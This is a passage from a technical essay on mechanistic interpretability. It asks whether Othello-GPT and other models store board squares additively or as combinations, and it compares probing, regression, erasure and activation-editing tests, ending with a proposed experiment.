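Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real networks, all of them vision models. The table shows results for DINOv3-B/16, a model pretrained on images without labels. The number after each slash is the score of an untrained copy. The cartoon scenes contain four people and two animals, and the properties are their 12 position coordinates. The photographs show faces labelled with 40 attributes, and the simple shapes come from the dSprites collection.

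| Measure | Cartoon scenes | Photographs | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.16 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.61 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.41 |

On the scenes and photographs, training clearly adds structure, but the properties explain only a modest part of the activation. For the scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on another. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the true positions for the pretrained model and 0.10 for the untrained one.

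A high reverse score can also mislead, as the simple shapes show. Position and size account for much of the variation between pixels in these images, and an untrained network that barely transforms the image preserves that variation. Comparing scores with those of an untrained network reveals the problem.

That comparison can make the trained network's features look more special than they are if the probe on the untrained network is poorly tuned. With a fixed regularization penalty, the probe scored only 0.33 for the untrained network on the cartoon scenes. The score doubled to 0.66 when Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation. The untrained features varied much less than the trained ones, so the fixed penalty had suppressed them.

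### Evidence that a model encodes a combination

None of these experiments tested combinations of squares, but their lessons apply to combinations too. A probe for a pattern of discs should do clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained network of the same width, with the penalty tuned separately for each. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess results, the best autoencoder feature for a legal *en passant* capture easily passes a similar comparison, but the best one for "can give check" doesn't.

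The weights can provide further evidence that a combination is not accidental. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied small networks trained on logical formulas. The inputs to an AND had matching patterns of positive and negative weights across a group of neurons, much more often than expected by chance. An accidental combination would not require a dedicated group of neurons.

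The combination should also explain a real share of the activation's variance beyond what the single squares explain, which reverse prediction can measure on boards. But a small share doesn't rule it out. If a pattern occurs on a fraction $p$ of boards and adds a vector of length $\alpha$ to the activation, that vector contributes a variance of

$$\alpha^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

If a square has three equally likely contents, a particular content of one square has probability $p = 1/3$ and a particular three-square pattern has $p = 1/27$. The pattern contributes about a sixth as much variance as the single content when their vectors are equally long. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based tests undervalue rare features, features in superposition and features that lie along a curve, so a model can rely on such a feature even if the feature scores badly on these tests.

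The amount of variance a combination explains also doesn't show whether the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may play no part in later computation. To show that the model uses a combination, researchers have to change it while leaving the single squares unchanged and check that the output changes as predicted. Single squares need to be tested by editing too, because in Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer Othello model, the board could be decoded but editing it did not steer the model's moves. If an edit to a combination has the predicted effect and equally large edits in other directions do not, this is good evidence that the model uses the combination, even if it explains very little of the variance.

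## Experiments that tell the encodings apart

An edit can show that a model uses a combination of squares, but researchers first have to find the combination, and a high probe score does not reliably identify it. The table lists five tests on which pure cases of the encodings differ. In the conjunctive case, the model keeps an additive record of the squares and adds features for some patterns. In the group case, it keeps only features such as "at least one of these squares is mine". In the joint case, it has one dimension for every combination of contents in a small block of squares. The floor is the accuracy that a probe can reach from other information, such as the contents of neighbouring squares.

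| Test | Additive | Conjunctive | Group | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict activations from single squares, then add pairs and lines | No gain | Gain from the stored patterns | Gain from pairs within a group | Large gain from every pair in a block |
| Train a square's probe with one set of neighbours, test it with another | Works, with a new threshold | Works less well for some neighbours | Works only if no neighbour switches the feature on | Fails |
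| Erase a square's directions and probe again | Linear and nonlinear probes fall to the floor | Nonlinear probe stays above the floor | Poor scores even before erasing | Linear probe falls to the floor, nonlinear probe stays near 100% |
| Change two squares, separately and together | Shifts in the activation add up | Sum misses the pattern's vector | Second change may add nothing | Sum is wrong for every pair in a block |
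| Edit a combination, keep single-square readouts fixed | No more effect than a random edit | Changes moves that use the pattern | Changes moves that depend on the group | Changes moves that depend on the block |

Real models can mix these cases. The Sudoku model's group features would also look additive in the tests with pair terms and double changes, because each is a plain sum of cells.

### Predicting activations from the board

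Instead of reading squares from an activation, we can predict the activation from the squares, which is the reverse prediction that Kutluozen and colleagues use. We first fit single-square effects, then add a term for each pair of squares and a vector $\lambda_L$ for each capturing line $L$:

$$x(s) \approx \mu + \sum_i \alpha_i(s_i) + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}(s_i, s_j) + \sum_{L} \lambda_L\, \mathbf{1}[L \text{ is on the board}]$$

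If the longer formula predicts activations better in games left out of the fit, the activations contain interactions. The test needs separate games because extra terms always improve the fit to the data used to fit them. In a fit to 100,000 independent positions, 7,566 useless pair terms would seem to explain about 7.6% of the leftover variance.

A joint code should produce a large gain. If it covers three squares with three equally likely contents each, single squares explain 23% of the variance, pairs add 46%, and triples add the remaining 31%. An additive record with a few extra patterns would produce a much smaller gain.

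Pair terms can also pick up something that has nothing to do with particular pairs. Othello-GPT adds a separate learned vector for each position in the sequence, so its activations may depend on the number of discs in a complicated way. If $o_i$ is 1 for an occupied square and 0 for an empty one, the square of that number is

$$\Big(\sum_i o_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i o_i + 2\sum_{i<j} o_i\, o_j$$

which contains every pair. A curved dependence on the stage of the game would therefore look like thousands of weak interactions. To avoid this, the first fit should already include a separate term for each move number, as well as the last move and the discs it flipped.

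Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured a similar interaction in six text models, between a word and its grammatical class. For a word such as "walk", they averaged the activations for its uses as a noun and as a verb. They then split these averages into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction $\gamma$. Noise makes any estimated vector longer on average, so they estimated each part twice, from separate halves of the data, and took the dot product:

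$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat\gamma_1 \cdot \hat\gamma_2] = |\gamma|^2$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. The interaction made up less than 1% of the word and class structure at the input and 5% to 24% after the last layer.

They also trained small networks on artificial data that contained no interaction. Networks with ReLU neurons still developed a statistically significant interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks. A detectable interaction is therefore weak evidence that a model stores combinations, and its size matters more than its statistical significance.

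### Training and testing with different neighbours

Suppose we train a probe for D4 only on boards where C4 and E4 are both yours, and test it on boards where both are mine. In a joint code, the test boards use dimensions that were always zero during training. The training data therefore gives no information about how to weight those dimensions, so the probe can't distinguish boards where D4 is mine from boards where it is yours.

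In a group code, the probe's accuracy on D4 depends on the neighbouring squares. If none of them is mine, "at least one of these squares is mine" means the same as "D4 is mine", and the probe works perfectly. If any neighbour is mine, the feature is on whether or not D4 is mine, so it gives no information about D4.

An additive code should pass, but it can fail if the test reuses the probe's training threshold. In the earlier example $x = a\,u + b\,v$, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, suppose $b = 0$ throughout training. The probe learns the weights $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.5. When $b = 1$, its score is 1 for $a = 0$ and 2 for $a = 1$, so it always predicts $a = 1$. The scores still differ by 1, as they did in training, and a threshold of 1.5 would separate them. We should choose a new threshold for each set of neighbours, or use the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

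Training on several sets of neighbours also helps, because the probe can then learn to ignore the neighbours. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) does this with eight conditions, four for each answer. It trains a linear classifier on three conditions for each answer, tests it on the remaining two, and averages the results over all 16 possible splits. In Othello, the eight conditions could be the eight possible combinations of owners for three occupied squares.

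The same paper uses a *parallelism score*, which measures whether the direction for a feature stays the same across conditions. For D4, we would subtract the average activation with D4 yours from the average with D4 mine, once for each set of neighbours, and compare the differences. In the earlier model that stores $A$ with length $\alpha$ and the product $AB$ with length $\gamma$, the cosine between the differences for $B = 1$ and $B = -1$ is

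$$\frac{\alpha^2 - \gamma^2}{\alpha^2 + \gamma^2}$$

The score is 1 without the product, 0.6 if the product is half as strong as $A$, and 0 if the two are equally strong. It can therefore detect an interaction too weak to make the probe fail.

Correlations between squares can lower the cosine even in an additive code. When D4 is mine, the discs around it are also more likely to be mine, by an amount that depends on C4 and E4, so the measured differences include the vectors of other squares. Subtracting the fitted effects of those squares first largely removes this problem.

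### How well would a probe do without the feature?

These results are hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe would do if the model lacked the feature. Garg turns this comparison into a general method. The researcher declares some restricted information, such as who placed each disc, and trains classifiers on it. Their best score is the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input, which is 100% in Othello because the moves determine the board. The share of the gap that a probe closes is

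$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg raised the Othello baseline by giving classifiers more information. Classifiers given only the move number and the square's location were right on 62% of squares. Information about the last four moves raised this to 66%, and information about disc placement gave the 80% and 81% mentioned earlier.

Those last two floors come from nonlinear classifiers. For linear classifiers, the floor from disc placement is 76% with black and white labels and 80% with mine and yours labels. The linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations scored 74.5% and 98.6%, so $U$ is −0.07 for black and white and 0.93 for mine and yours.

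Garg also trained linear probes on the activation and the placement facts together. Compared with probes trained on the placement facts alone, these were 0.1 percentage points less accurate for black and white and 18 points more accurate for mine and yours. This comparison is useful when an activation has discarded some of the simple facts, because it measures only what the activation adds.

To test for combinations, we could check whether a linear probe explains more of a pattern's variance than a perfect record of single squares would allow. Accuracy can't show this difference, because an additive code already allows a perfect score for every AND. In the earlier examples, a perfect record of single squares explains two thirds of the variance for a pattern of two squares and 23% for a pattern of three.

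### Erasing the known directions

If a model stores a square's state in more than one way, a probe should still be able to read it after we remove the directions we know. Singh and colleagues tested this on Othello-GPT at the end of layer 5. Two directions are enough to describe a three-way probe, so they zeroed each activation's components along those two and retrained the probe on the same 50,000 games. Its accuracy on 10,000 test games fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the board representation is unique.

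The result rules out a second linear copy. If the model also stored the square accurately along other directions, the retrained probe would have found it, because both probes were trained the same way.

A drop in linear accuracy after erasure does not rule out a nonlinear copy. Suppose the model stores $A$, $B$ and $AB$ along three perpendicular directions. Erasing $A$ leaves $B$ and $AB$, whose product is $A$. A nonlinear probe can compute that product and recover $A$ perfectly, but a linear probe can't. If the three components have equal lengths, this code is equivalent to a joint code for two squares. A joint encoding could therefore also produce a sharp drop in linear accuracy like the one Singh and colleagues found.

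The 33% accuracy is puzzling because it matches random guessing among three labels, whereas always choosing the most common label would be right on 46% of squares in Garg's positions. Singh and colleagues do not mention balancing the labels. Even if they did balance them, correlations between neighbouring squares should let a probe do somewhat better than chance, so a repeat of the experiment should include the floor.

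After a linear probe's direction is erased, a retrained nonlinear probe can succeed even on a purely additive code. In the example with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the probe direction for $a$ is $(1, -1)$. Erasing it leaves a single number, $a/2 + b$. This number is different for each of the four boards (0, ½, 1 or 1½), so a nonlinear probe can still read $a$ from it. Erasing $u$, the vector that the model adds for $a$, leaves only $b$. For this test, we should therefore erase the single-square vectors estimated by the regression rather than the probe's weights.

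Houghton and colleagues used linear probes to look for leftover interactions. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs across all words, then trained a separate probe for each word. In the largest model of each of two families, these probes still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84% accuracy. Chance was 50% in both tasks.

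In Othello, we could erase the vectors for D4 and train a new linear probe only on boards where E4 is mine. On those boards $B$ is fixed at 1, so $AB$ equals $A$ and a linear probe can read the interaction. This test is more convincing than one with a powerful nonlinear probe, because a linear probe would score low without the interaction, while a nonlinear one might compute D4 from many other squares.

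### Changing one square and then two

Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, as did Nanda and colleagues. Hazineh and colleagues edited each square in turn at layer 6 and recorded how the score of one chosen move changed. The score rose when the edit should have made an illegal move legal, and fell when it should have made a legal move illegal.

We could extend such a map to pairs of squares by checking whether the effects of two edits add up. If $L_0$ is the original score, $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the scores after single edits and $L_{ij}$ is the score after both, the interaction is

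$$D = L_{ij} - L_i - L_j + L_0$$

However, the rules of the game can make $D$ large whatever the encoding. Suppose C6 is empty, B6 is mine, and A6, on the left edge of the board, is yours. Changing the owner of only one disc does not allow a capture from C6, but changing both does. The score for C6 should rise only after the double edit, even if the model stores every square separately and combines them later.

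*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies a similar test to the outputs of text models. The paper argues that if a model retrieved facts from one store regardless of the task, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. The interaction between fact and task accounted for about 10% of the variance at the end of the first training stage, and for 21% to 23% after post-training. This is evidence against a simple sum, but because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, the effects can fail to add up even when the model retrieves facts from one store.

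To learn about the encoding, we have to compare activations instead of scores. In an additive code, $x_{ij} - x_i - x_j + x_0$ is zero when the other squares stay the same. We can also add the edits for two squares and check whether the model predicts the legal moves on the new board. The model did so in the multi-square edits by Lee and colleagues described earlier, though it may have recomputed any stored patterns after the edit.

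Editing only one late layer would give the network less room to recompute what was edited. In their paper on the definition of a world model, Li and colleagues note that editing a single layer of Othello-GPT has an effect, but that controlling a world model may require edits at several layers because the network may build and use it across layers. If a late double edit failed, the model might be relying on stored patterns, or it might have already finished using the board. Single edits at the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.

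A successful edit also does not prove that we have found the exact vectors. In *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers with several world models, edits using a different game's probe worked nearly as well as edits using the correct one.

### Editing only the combination

The most direct test changes a combination while leaving the single-square readouts alone. If $q$ is a candidate direction for a pattern and $P$ projects onto the space of all single-square probe directions, we can add

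$$q' = q - Pq$$

to the activation without changing any linear readout of a square. If the model uses the pattern, the matching move's score should change more than it does after random edits of the same size.

No real board corresponds to the edited activation, because the product of $A$ and $B$ cannot be −1 when both are 1. The model's response may show which record it relies on, but it may also be a reaction to an activation unlike any in training. The projection can also remove part of the feature. In the text models of Houghton and colleagues, 7% to 24% of the interaction lay in directions shared with the word and class effects.

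Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on text models in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. They described an event lasting from, say, January 13 to March 13, and asked when an equally long event starting on May 13 would end. To answer July, the model has to work out the two-month gap between January and March and add it to May.

They tried all $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations of three months and split the activation at the last token into single-month effects, pair interactions and a three-way interaction. Because every combination occurs equally often, these parts are uncorrelated, and we can remove an interaction without removing the average effect of any single month. Equal frequencies are much harder to arrange in Othello, where the contents of squares are correlated.

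Llama-3.1-8B had the correct answer among its top three in 85% of cases. Around layers 15 to 17, removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced its accuracy. Keeping only this interaction and the overall average preserved performance until about layer 17. From layer 18, accuracy depended on the three-way interaction instead, and keeping only that interaction and the average made the model more accurate than leaving the activation unchanged.

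The first pair's interaction depended mainly on the gap between the months, and replacing the vector for one gap with the vector for another shifted the model's answer accordingly. This is good evidence that a language model can store and use a combination that appears in neither its input nor its final answer. The three-way interaction is less surprising because it corresponds to the answer.

The interactions in the other two pairs of months also depended on the gap between the months, but removing those interactions had little effect on accuracy. Control experiments suggest that this pattern can arise simply because the months appear in the same text. A clear geometric pattern is therefore not enough to show that the model uses an interaction.

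In Othello-GPT, the direction for legal moves is a natural candidate for such edits. Cao and colleagues found directions for legal moves and for three kinds of rule violation, but left editing along them for future work.

### Comparing whole arrangements

The tests so far examine squares and patterns that researchers chose. Yuan and Søgaard argue that separate probes miss relations between squares and do not show how a model arranges information globally. They also point out that probing cannot measure how meaningful a plot of probe weights is, even when it looks meaningful, as the board-like plots by Li and colleagues do.

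Their alternative is to align two models. They give both models the same moves and look for a linear map $W$ that turns one model's final activations $F_1$ into the other's, $F_2$:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|W F_1 - F_2\|$$

The map was found using 1,000 games, then tested on new games by measuring the cosine similarity of the aligned activations. On random games, the similarity was 0.93 for GPT-2 and BART and 0.74 for LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Aligning models without specifying which activations belonged together gave similar scores.

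The usual form of their alignment method allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, so it is sensitive to the encoding. In an additive code with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the squared distance between two fully occupied boards is proportional to the number of squares that differ. In a joint code for a block, two boards are equally far apart whether one square in the block differs or all of them do.

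But high similarity shows only that two models share an arrangement, not what that arrangement is. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and models at that stage chose an illegal move in 24% to 38% of random-game positions. To learn more about the encoding, we could align a well-trained Othello-GPT with artificial activations from a known additive or joint code.

### A proposed experiment on Othello-GPT

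This proposed design combines the regression, floors and edits described above. It uses lines of exactly three squares that end at the edge of the board, such as C6 through B6 to A6. There are 76 such lines, counting each start square and direction separately.

**Data.** The experiments would use 200,000 new random games, with activations recorded after layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0). They would use moves 15 to 50, because Othello-GPT makes more errors near the end of the game. They would leave out positions after a pass, because the input does not mark passes and Garg found that the model's accuracy drops from 99.94% to 98.67% right after one. All positions from one game would stay in the same data split.

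**Measurement.** On half of the games, fit single-square effects, move number, the last move and its flips, and subtract these fitted effects from the activations in the other half. For each line, select positions in which the last two squares are occupied. Let $m(b, a)$ be the average leftover activation when B6 belongs to player $b$ and A6 to player $a$. The interaction is

$$I = m(\text{yours}, \text{mine}) - m(\text{yours}, \text{yours}) - m(\text{mine}, \text{mine}) + m(\text{mine}, \text{yours})$$

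Estimate $I$ on two separate sets of games and use the dot product as its squared size, as Houghton and colleagues do.

**Comparisons.** Measure $I$ in three situations. In one, C6 is empty and no other line makes it legal. In another, C6 is empty and some other line already makes it legal. In the last, C6 is mine, so the owners of B6 and A6 cannot affect which moves along that row are legal. The encodings make different predictions:

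| Situation | Additive | Conjunctive (one feature per line) | Group ("C6 is legal") | Joint (these three squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 empty, no other line | Zero | Present | Present | Present |
| C6 empty, another line makes it legal | Zero | Present | Zero | Present |
| C6 mine | Zero | Zero | Zero | Present |

A model that counts the lines that make C6 legal would also look conjunctive in this table. Comparing the directions of $I$ for the five edge lines that start at C6 would test for such a count. Parallel directions would favour a count, and clearly different directions would favour a separate feature for each line.

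The controls are the same measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture and on artificial additive activations for the same boards. Adding pattern vectors of known length to some of the artificial activations tests whether the method recovers them. An interaction counts as present only if its share of the variance is clearly larger than in both the untrained network and the purely additive activations, and if this holds in at least 95% of random resamples of the games.

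**Edits.** This test would remove the single-square probe directions from $I$ and add the remainder after layer 5 on boards where C6 is empty but illegal. It would subtract the remainder on boards where C6 is legal only through this line. It would then compare the effects with those of random edits of equal length and of interaction vectors for other moves, and report separately how much of the change comes directly from the final readout and how much passes through the later layers.

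These edits also address an ambiguity in the measurement. The model might track where the opponent could move, and the opponent could capture B6 by playing C6 when B6 is mine and A6 is yours. Tracking this would also contribute to $I$, but it should not affect the score for the player's own move to C6.

The final step is to subtract the vector for this line on boards where C6 is legal only through C7 and C8. If the score for C6 falls as much as before, the lines share a feature. If it hardly changes, the model has separate features for them.

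**Reading the results.** The group pattern is expected after layer 7, because the last activation has to encode legality, so the earlier layers are more informative. If the interaction is zero in those layers in all three situations, the residual stream probably keeps an additive record, with patterns confined to the neurons. If the interaction also appears when C6 is mine, and edits show that later layers use it, that would favour a joint encoding. If it passes the first comparison but editing it has no effect, that would favour an accidental combination.
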